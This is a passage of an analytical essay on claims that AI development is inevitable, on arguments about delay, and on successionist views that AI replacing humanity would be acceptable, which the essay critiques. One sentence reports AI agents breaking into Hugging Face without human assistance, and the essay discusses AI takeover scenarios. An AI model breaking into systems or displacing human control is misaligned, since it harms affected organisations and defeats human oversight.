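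These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Aluminium would still have become cheap if Hall had never worked on it. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry. When two people with the same knowledge take the same next step, this shows that the step was easy given that knowledge, but not that everyone had to acquire that knowledge.

The route to modern AI included several decisions that could have gone differently. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although publishing wasn't the most profitable choice. OpenAI started as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and most people there didn't think ChatGPT would succeed. Drago believes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but even a difference of three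 years would be enough to show that the timing wasn't fixed. (Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people and not replace them, so he has something to sell, as Mechanize does.)

Simultaneous inventions are also much easier to notice than missed ones, because rival inventors leave patents and a missed invention leaves no record. Sometimes a lone early example shows that an invention was possible long before others made anything like it. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a complex geared machine for tracking the heavens, and according to Drago nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century.

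### Civilisations that never met

The second piece of evidence comes from societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigated fields, street grids, money, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this with evolution, which produced very similar eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as octopuses.

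Drago's counterexample is the wheel, which Mechanize's founders list among the things that separate civilisations invented. People in ancient Mexico made wheeled toys but not wheeled carts. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but used no wheeled vehicles on them. Historians sometimes explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago isn't convinced, because people can push a wheelbarrow, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals.

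A determinist can answer that Mexico eventually got carts. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, because if every missing technology counts as late, no history could contradict the theory. His complaint is fair, though a determinist could meet it by predicting that a specific technology will appear by a specific date.

People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, and people in Mexico began more than two thousand years later. That both did so supports the claim that some technologies come eventually, but the gap is evidence against the claim that their timing is fixed. Governments are now arguing about delaying AI by a few months or years, and a pattern with gaps of two thousand years doesn't show that such delays are impossible.

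An invention can also have very different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, and movable type changed China much less than it changed Europe.

### What people have managed to stop

Barnett and colleagues argue that human cloning and nuclear power, which look like counterexamples, do not refute their view. They say nuclear power was easy to limit because coal, gas and dams do the same job about as cheaply. Cloning, they say, has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They expect control to fail when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they consider nuclear weapons the true test.

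| Technology | What people prevented or slowed | For how long | Means | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | The birth of cloned children (no confirmed case) | About 30 years, since Dolly the sheep | National bans, limits on funding, scientists' own refusal | Cloning of animals, and of human embryos for stem cells |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Construction of new reactors | About 35 years from the late 1970s | High costs, weak demand, strict rules, public opposition | Existing reactors |
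| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to most countries able to build them | Since the 1960s | A treaty, inspections, alliances | Nine countries' arsenals |
| Strong encryption | Exports of American software | Part of the 1990s | Export controls, prosecutions | Worldwide spread over the internet |

Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning is a weak test of whether people can give up something valuable. Few parents want a cloned child, and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, so people gave up very little by not cloning humans. Barnett and colleagues also argue that one generation is too short to tell, but this matters less for AI safety, because thirty years would be plenty of time for most of the safety work that researchers want to do.

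Cloning is also direct evidence against the claim that a technology's form is fixed. Researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Scientists kept improving the technique while laws and professional norms ruled out using it to produce children. The laws were incomplete, since the United States has never passed a national ban.

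Mechanize's founders exaggerate when they describe nuclear power in America as nearly ended, because reactors still produce close to a fifth of the country's electricity. Construction did nearly end, but high costs were a large part of the reason, so it wasn't purely society's choice. Comparing France and Germany is more informative, because they had similar economies and the same physics applied in both. France built reactors until they supplied most of its electricity, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

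Another weakness of the argument about substitutes is that people can create them on purpose. Drago notes that fossil fuels had no good competitor for a long time. Governments and investors then funded wind and solar power for years before either could compete on price. People still burn a lot of coal, but wind and solar are now viable alternatives, which they weren't in 1980.

Nuclear power also shows how much safeguards can vary within one technology. When a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, a containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no full containment building, and the people living nearby fared much worse.

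The history of nuclear weapons partly supports Mechanize's argument, since several states built them for military advantage and no treaty has abolished them. But President Kennedy worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, many others could build them and haven't, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Individual decisions have mattered too. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so.

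Barnett and colleagues also mention Catholic rulers' censorship of printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption. All three failed, and each was meant to restrict something people could copy, such as a book, a drawing or a program. People can also copy an open-weight AI model once its developer has released it, but they cannot copy the chips needed to train a new frontier model.

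Delaying a technology that arrives anyway still counts as steering, but only if people use the time to change what arrives or how ready they are for it. Holding back a flood for two days, for example, won't keep the water out of a valley for good, but it may give everyone there time to leave.

### Whether AI must replace workers, and whether it should

Barnett and colleagues think AI is especially hard to restrain because a machine could in principle do any task. In their example, a company that cleans rooms can give a worker a vacuum or a robotic arm, but the worker still has to be in the room. If the company instead builds a robot that works alone, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Since nearly every job allows the same choice, they expect full automation to outcompete tools that assist workers, and countries that refuse it to fall far behind.

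This is a good argument that full automation will be profitable wherever it works, but it doesn't follow that every government must allow it. Airlines could save money by putting one pilot in the cockpit, but regulators still require two on large passenger jets. Single-pilot jets may be coming, as a determinist might reply, but the requirement gives passengers a second pilot in the meantime.

Drago thinks AI built to assist people could stay competitive for a long time. Workers who fear for their jobs will pay for tools that keep them useful. These workers outnumber the companies buying replacements for them, so the toolmakers could improve their products faster. He also suggests building highly capable systems for single fields, and personal AIs that learn from one person's knowledge and serve only that person. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so he thinks they could shift the field by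 choosing to work on such projects. He admits he can't guarantee success. His case relied partly on how clumsy AI agents were in 2025, and that part is much weaker now because agents broke into Hugging Face without human assistance in July 2026.

Mechanize's founders also claim that full automation is desirable, so people should speed it up. They expect great wealth, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. This claim needs its own argument, because something inevitable can still be worth postponing. A blogger who is more of a determinist than most complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that Mechanize's essay supports this claim with a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence.

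Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, has himself described how automation could go badly. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. This forecast is consistent with Mechanize's optimism about automation, because people might live on investments or government payments instead of wages. Mechanize expects the wealth to spread widely, since rich countries already redistribute a lot of money through taxes.

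Drago doubts that this would last once governments no longer needed people's work. He points to countries that live on oil revenue, many of which treat their citizens poorly. Whether or not he is right, if most people's income is going to depend on redistribution, it would be sensible to set it up before wages disappear, which is a reason to want more time.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

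Developers can also use determinism as an excuse. If somebody was going to build the technology anyway, the company that builds it seems to have done no harm. Drago calls this outlook "technocalvinism" because it leaves people blameless for what they do. The name refers to John Calvin's teaching that God decides who is saved before they are born.

If two neighboring shops both sell cigarettes to a twelve-year-old, each owner can truthfully say that the child would otherwise have gone next door. But if both refused, the child would go home without cigarettes, so the excuse is false for the two owners together. It is therefore a poor argument against regulation, and quite a good argument for a law that binds both shops.

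For a single company, as in the race game, what counts is the risk that its own haste adds. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that a company brings a dangerous capability forward by three months. Suppose too that each month of preparation would have lowered the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The company's choice then costs

3 × 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points.

If the chance of disaster would have been 5 per cent, it is now 5.6 per cent, even though the technology would have come anyway. An engineer whose work brings the capability forward by one day raises the chance by just under 0.007 percentage points, or about one in 15,000.

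Whether the excuse works depends on the assumptions. If a rival was only one month behind, the company has brought the capability forward by one month, and hurrying adds only 0.2 points of risk. Hurrying adds no risk if the rival would have finished on the same day with the same safeguards, or if nobody would have used the extra months to prepare. If the company is so much more careful than its rival that finishing first lowers the risk by 1 point, hurrying reduces the risk by 0.4 points overall. A company that relies on the excuse is therefore making a claim about its rivals' speed and care, and ought to support that claim with evidence.

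Some philosophers think this calculation leaves something out. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. If only results matter, George should accept the job and work slowly. Williams objected that this treats George only as a means of producing results and ignores his deepest commitments, which are a large part of who he is.

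Anthropic's argument for staying in front resembles the case for George taking the job, which is that somebody worse would otherwise do it. Mechanize can't use that defence, because it doesn't claim to be keeping somebody worse out and it wants the work to go faster.

### Studies of inevitability as rhetoric

Several researchers regard claims that AI development is inevitable as rhetoric that serves AI companies. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped statements from the hearings by theme, and inevitability was one of the three main themes. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said he didn't expect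 a pause to happen. Leach argues that the industry promotes the idea of inevitability and that senators then adopt it.

The quotations show that both groups talked this way, but not who persuaded whom. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally mentioned it at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Leach also writes that belief in inevitability made Blumenthal unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence. Leach did the coding herself and doesn't report how often each theme came up, so it is hard to judge how typical her examples are.

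She also finds it contradictory that witnesses called AI unstoppable and then warned that strict rules would hold it back. The statements are consistent if the witnesses meant that AI will be developed somewhere, and that American law affects how soon that happens and whether it happens in America first. But in that case they had no grounds for telling senators that AI development could not be steered.

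In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman describes a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" and sums up years of research in the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that such phrases hide the decisions of particular companies and investors. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) makes the same criticism of Altman's remarks about "compounding" progress. This reading is convincing for Altman but less so for Amodei. The main passage Barkett cites from Amodei describes democracy and the rule of law as where humanity was heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

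*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts: Andreessen's manifesto, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that AI will wipe out humanity, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms. The paper finds determinism in all three and calls MIRI's statement fatalistic. But MIRI wants governments to create an international "off switch" for AI development, so its statement is pessimistic rather than fatalistic.

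Textual studies can show which words people choose and what those words leave out, but not whether speakers believe what they say, whether listeners come to agree, or whether a law would otherwise have turned out differently. Barkett says his method doesn't cover how readers react, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open how such stories reach policymakers. Researchers could test part of this by giving two randomly chosen groups the same article, one version with the language of inevitability and one without, and asking both groups whether they support regulation. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether AI is inevitable, because a claim that is useful to a company can still be true.

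### A belief that could make itself true

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that believing human-level AI is inevitable can help bring it about. If company and government leaders think that it is certain to come, and that whoever builds it first will gain a huge advantage, they will spend heavily to be first. Their spending then makes its arrival more likely, which seems to prove them right. Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

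Belief can't make a machine work if the science is wrong. Alchemists believed for centuries that they could turn lead into gold, and they failed. But belief can affect how early people build a machine that is possible and how much care they take. Fisher and Severini argue for this effect but don't measure it, and companies might have invested just as much without this belief, in pursuit of ordinary profits.

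Confident forecasts of technology can be unreliable. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who doubts that technology will keep accelerating, made the opposite mistake. In 2005 he fitted a flattening curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

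If belief in inevitability speeds up the race, doubts about it could slow it down. Fisher and Severini quote Altman, who in 2021 called technological progress "unstoppable". His November 2026 proposal to limit superintelligence may have some effect even before anyone agrees on a limit, because companies that think a leading rival might hold back have less reason to hurry.

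## The view that acceleration is a duty, even if AI replaces humans

Accelerationists want powerful AI as soon as possible, whereas someone who merely believes that AI is unstoppable may wish it weren't. Some accelerationists consider delay morally wrong. Most argue on humane grounds that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, so each year of delay means more deaths. A smaller group accepts successionism, the belief that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Many accelerationists reject it, including the best known, Marc Andreessen.

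### Andreessen's case against delay

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are falling and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. He thinks the benefits spread widely, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. He expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, so he says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

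His best example is nuclear power. He blames its decline on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mostly through air pollution, so the campaigners who stopped reactors for safety reasons probably caused deaths. Few people noticed, because nobody can identify the victims. Delaying AI medicine could cause similar hidden harm.

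"Murder" is still the wrong word for slowing AI. Someone who delays a drug to test it is trying to save lives, and may succeed. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The pacing proposals of 2026 would leave a hospital free to use a small program that reads scans, but they would slow the most capable general models. Andreessen's objection applies to these proposals because those models might produce the largest medical advances.

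Andreessen hasn't retreated from the manifesto since. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) re-released their podcast about it on New Year's Day. In April he called stories about AI job losses "all fake", and in May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would give workers a "universal basic superpower", according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. But he also praised bots to Rogan because they never get sick or complain to the personnel department. In the manifesto, he promises higher wages because technology makes workers more productive. An employer who replaces a designer with a bot also raises productivity, but the designer doesn't get the money, so Andreessen's argument about prosperity depends on who receives the gains.

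Wanting AI quickly can be a reason to support pacing. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In nuclear power, for example, the accident at Three Mile Island hardened public opposition and helped stop construction for decades, so more care in the 1970s might have given America more reactors.

### What a year's delay costs

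The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year. New medicine can sometimes prevent a large share of these deaths quickly. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that covid vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AI medicine would also prevent 20 million deaths in its first year, and that a one-year delay to AI means those people die. Suppose too that the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by *d*. With 8 billion people alive, it saves *d* × 8 billion lives on average. The lives lost and saved are equal when

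*d* = 20 million / 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that an extra year of alignment research might reduce the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point. If so, a one-year delay would prevent 80 million deaths on average and cause 20 million. If the figure is 0.1 points, the delay would prevent only 8 million, and Andreessen is right that waiting causes more deaths than it prevents.

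That calculation ignores everyone who hasn't been born. Suppose that 1 trillion more people will be born if humanity survives, which would take a little under 8,000 years at today's birth rate. The answer then depends on how much each of their lives counts compared with a life today:

| Weight of a future life | Lives that extinction would cost, after weighting | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
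|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 billion | 1 in 400 |
| 1% | 18 billion | 1 in 900 |
| 10% | 108 billion | 1 in 5,400 |
| 100% | 1,008 billion | 1 in 50,400 |

Someone who gives future people full weight should accept the delay for a benefit 126 times smaller than the one required by someone who gives them none. Economists often reduce the weight of future benefits by a fixed percentage each year, known as the discount rate. At 3 per cent, a benefit 100 years away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today, and one 500 years away counts for less than a millionth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that without discounting, a future in which humanity survives for ever is always better than one in which it dies out, but with discounting, faster growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later.

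Other assumptions could change the result for people of any generation. The delay saves nobody if researchers waste the time, and it may do harm if a careless rival takes the lead. But new drugs need trials and factories, so AI might save far fewer than 20 million people in its first year. AI could also protect humanity from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the risk from waiting, from dangers such as asteroids, at only 0.003 per cent a year, which is too small to justify hurrying. But it adds that other future technologies could be as dangerous as AI, in which case getting AI sooner might make people safer overall.

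### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, so his new paper surprised many of his readers. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in an operation but will die without one. Everyone alive today, he says, will likewise die eventually if nobody builds superintelligence.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about another 1,400 years, because even healthy young people have accidents. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it immediately raises life expectancy if

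(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits are for a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Few of Bostrom's opponents want to wait for ever, so the more useful question is whether to wait another year. Bostrom assumes that people face a constant yearly risk of death until superintelligence arrives, which must be 2.5 per cent if they are to live another 40 years on average. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, waiting a year then raises life expectancy only if it cuts that chance by at least about 2 percentage points.

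But 62 million deaths are less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, a cut in risk of a little over half a percentage point is enough to justify waiting for the coming year. A cut of 1 point a year would therefore favour launching at once under Bostrom's assumption, but waiting under the actual death rate. Each further year of waiting would be harder to justify, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they grew older.

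Bostrom also calculates the best waiting time for many combinations of risk and safety progress. The best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Launching early can make sense when safety progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or when it is very fast, because a short wait is enough. For many of these combinations, he would move quickly to a very capable system and then pause briefly before using it fully. Someone who accepts his conclusions could therefore support a condition on release, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

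Longer life matters more than money in these calculations, because doubling people's income doesn't make them twice as happy. Bostrom mentions a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner tolerates much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising growth.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In a note to the online version, Bostrom says that choosing the best timing overall would mean considering other important factors too. In 2003 he considered future people and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

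The mathematician Olle Häggström is angry about the omission. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom can always disown the conclusion by saying that he only calculated what one moral view implies, while policymakers may take it literally. He also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. His main objection is that a patient agrees to surgery, whereas nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence. He wants the consent of a solid majority, but not unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison can't meet this objection, because it treats 8 billion people as one patient.

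### From Moravec to "effective accelerationism"

Successionists want superintelligence, or would accept it, even if no people remain, whereas Bostrom wants it for the sake of people alive today. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a friendly version of the successionist view in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes and eventually take over, much as parents expect their children to outlive them. The British philosopher Nick Land presented a much colder version in the 1990s, describing capitalism as a kind of intelligence that was building itself out of human activity. In his essay *Meltdown*, he wrote that nothing human would make it out of the near future.

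Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but gives it the opposite meaning. He calls it perhaps the most pro-human thing there is and writes, "All the machines work for us." He lists Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but the list also includes Bertrand Russell and Andy Warhol, so it is poor evidence of what Andreessen believes.

Two other names on the list are online accounts that helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement begun in 2022. One of them, Beff Jezos, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic account, notes that Verdon's computing company, Extropic, has raised $14.1 million. Verdon therefore has a commercial as well as a philosophical reason to favour rapid AI development.

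Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, base that philosophy on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture useful energy and use it up. They take this from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed it as part of an explanation of how life began.
2. Living things do this well, and do more of it by reproducing. Evolution favours those that reproduce best.
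3. Intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies and markets do the same on a larger scale, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations, and people should follow its "will" by speeding them up.

"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, because intelligence will need non-biological forms to spread to the stars. It describes only parts of the movement, including Verdon, as "post-humanist", so a person can support e/acc without wanting humans to disappear.

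Even if the first three steps are correct, the fourth doesn't follow, because a physical tendency can't show what is good. A reader made this point in a comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. If a doctor refused to treat your mother's cancer because the universe tends to return the nutrients in her body to the soil, the doctor might be right about the nutrients, but you would still want her treated. A forest fire isn't good just because it uses up energy quickly.

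The premise also gives no reason to hurry, because thermodynamics determines the direction of a change but not its speed. At ordinary pressure, for example, diamond tends to turn into graphite, but too slowly to affect jewellery.

Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument against central control. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher relating the speed of evolution to how much fitness varies within a population. They infer that society should allow many experiments, because officials can't predict which will work. This is often good advice for businesses, since other bakeries can learn from one that fails, but it is bad advice for an experiment that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

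### The argument that resisting replacement is prejudice

One prominent successionist is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards. In a 2023 talk, he said that AI could displace humans from existence and that "we should not resist succession, but embrace and prepare for it", according to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*. The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of general AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally worthy that people would gladly let it govern in their place.

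The reasoning behind such views runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes a mind valuable is what it can experience, understand or do, whatever it is made of.
2. A machine could have all of these abilities.
3. Future machines will have them to a far greater degree than people.
4. Preferring people merely because they are human is therefore a prejudice, like racism. Philosophers call it speciesism, a word they first used about the treatment of animals.
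5. So people shouldn't resist if such machines replace them.

Many people who fear AI accept the first two steps. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has said that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He doesn't think anyone faces this choice now, and he said he worries that "the organism won't be better". Sutton and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what people are likely to build, which is enough for Sutton to welcome AI succession and Yudkowsky to oppose it.

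The argument's last step is its weakest, because equal moral status gives no one a right to displace others. If a family of brilliant musicians moves in next door, they deserve the same respect as everyone else on the street, but they have no right to take your house just because they would enjoy it more. A successionist can reply that future minds will surpass people as much as people surpass ants, so their interests will count for more. But by that reasoning, the interests of very clever people should already count for more than everyone else's, which hardly anyone accepts.

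People can doubt human-centred AI without concluding that AI should be allowed to replace humans. In *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, Bratton compares AI to Copernicus's discovery that the Earth isn't the centre of the universe, and he questions whether there are self-evident human values for engineers to build into machines. But astronomers didn't decide the Earth was dispensable when they learned it wasn't central, and people who accept Bratton's comparison need not decide that humans are.

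### Would the successors be worth having?

An AI could be clever enough to take control but feel nothing, leaving nobody to enjoy the future it built. It could also be conscious but care only about something people would find pointless.

Jezos and bayeslord answer that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They offer no evidence that consciousness gives machines an advantage. Evolution favors whatever reproduces, and bacteria do very well even though few people think they have much of an inner life. Faggella's answer is better, since he would hand over power only to a successor that deserved it. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, let alone for moral worth, and people may be unable to take power back from a superintelligence that turns out not to deserve it. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore has a strong reason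 to want careful testing first.

Successionists sometimes answer that delay also means losing galaxies, because they are moving out of reach. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) replies that even if humanity loses one galaxy for each year of delay, it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct. Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach. If a year's delay reduced the chance of a worthless future by one in a million, it would save 1,000 galaxies on average and lose one. A successionist can reject this conclusion only by being almost certain that any AI that replaced people would use the galaxies well.

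### People alive now, and their consent

Sutton compares AIs to children. In a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents wouldn't, but they hold a toddler's hand near traffic and expect their adult children not to kill them. Treating AIs as children would therefore give people duties towards them without obliging anyone to accept extinction.

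The interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species die out eventually. If people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK". But every person dies eventually too, and that doesn't make killing acceptable. People alive now have plans, children and friends, and they would lose them all however good their successors were.

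A successionist could avoid this objection by describing a peaceful change. Over several centuries, people might have fewer children or gradually merge with machines, while AI looked after those who remained. If everyone chose this freely, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But this version gives no reason to hurry, or to oppose safety measures that protect people in the meantime.

Häggström's demand for consent applies even more strongly to replacement than to Bostrom's gamble, because Bostrom at least wants to extend the lives of the people at risk. Jezos and bayeslord argue that humans would never have appeared if every earlier species had feared the new ones that branched off from it. That may be true, and people can be glad that they exist, but the earlier species had no say, while humans can foresee their replacement and refuse it. Humans also have something to lose because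 they already exist, and an AI that is never built does not.

Frank Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, finds a contradiction in treating humanity as expendable while giving it a grand cosmic role as a stepping stone. This objection is weaker, because something can be both important and expendable. Builders need a scaffold to put up a house, for example, and take it down afterwards. The problem with treating people the same way is that they care what happens to them.

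### Who holds the view, and how much influence they have

Reports about successionists often mix what people wrote with what somebody heard them say. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued with Elon Musk about AI at a party and accused him of being "speciesist". Truthdig attributes to Page a sentence calling digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the wording is Tegmark's summary of Page's view. Landymore dates the argument to Musk's birthday party in 2015, while Slashdot's extracts date it to 2017, the year the book came out. The story is probably true in outline, since Tegmark and Musk were both there and both tell it, but Musk was Page's opponent in the argument.

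| Who | Where they work or worked | Best evidence of their view |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Carnegie Mellon University | His own book |
| Nick Land | University of Warwick, until the late 1990s | His own essays |
| Guillaume Verdon | Extropic, which he founded | Notes that he co-wrote |
| Richard Sutton | University of Alberta | His own talk and interview |
| Daniel Faggella | Emerj, a research firm that he founded | His own posts and interview |
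| Larry Page | Alphabet; no longer chief executive | Tegmark's and Musk's recollections |
| Unnamed AI researchers | Not stated | Jaron Lanier's recollections |

Nobody in the table runs a frontier developer. Page comes closest, as one of the controlling shareholders of Google DeepMind's parent company. Sutton has great prestige among researchers, and he made his remarks openly. Landymore's headline is about top figures secretly hoping for human extinction, but even he says Sutton isn't "calling the shots at big tech firms".

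Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who speaks for himself rather than the company, is the main source for the claim that this view has a wider following. He told the Wall Street Journal that the number of believers is small but that they hold "stations of great influence". In an interview that Truthdig quotes, however, he said that "a lot of" the people he talks to believe it would be good to wipe out humanity. He described a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become too attached to the human species. Lanier knows the industry well, but his evidence consists of impressions from conversations, and people remember striking remarks more easily than ordinary ones.

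Forecasts can also look like endorsements. Musk has called humanity a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Truthdig includes him among the believers in a digital future, though it distinguishes people who expect that future from people who want it. Musk's remark is a forecast, and according to Tegmark, Musk sided with humanity against Page.

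*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* examined 14 texts by AI leaders from 2017 to 2025 and found a wide range of attitudes, which became more polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. It measured how much the writers trusted technology to solve problems, which doesn't show whether they would accept AI replacing humans. Andreessen, for example, trusts technology about as much as anyone does, but he expects it to help the human population grow to 50 billion.

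## The view that catastrophe may come and nobody can stop it

Few people who build AI say both that it might kill everyone and that they can do nothing about it. Elon Musk comes closest. Unlike the successionists, he hopes people survive. He has warned about AI for longer than most of the industry, and his statements about the danger have changed much less than his view of what to do about it.

### Musk's warnings from 2014 to 2025

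In a 2014 talk at MIT, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The AI critic Gary Marcus recalls in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that Musk compared AI's makers to the man in a story who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Musk says he used his only private meeting with President Obama to argue for AI regulation.

In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Within weeks, Fortune (2023) reported that he was planning his own AI company. He later said he hadn't expected anyone to agree to the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared many of his fears, thought the request made no sense because the research would happen in China instead, according to another Fortune (2023) article.

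On the day he launched xAI in July 2023, Musk said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem "realistic". He would instead try to "grow an AI in a good way", according to NBC San Diego. He still thought people could influence the outcome, since he believed that how they train AI affects how dangerous it becomes.

In October 2024, Elon Musk said there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad". His company xAI was then reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $40 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*).

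At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. This is callous, but it isn't quite fatalism, because someone who wants to see a catastrophe may still try to prevent it. The remark alarmed Marcus, who had thought extinction extremely unlikely. Partly because of it and xAI's trouble controlling Grok, he raised his estimate of the probability of extinction to about 3 per cent.

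### The interview of July 2026

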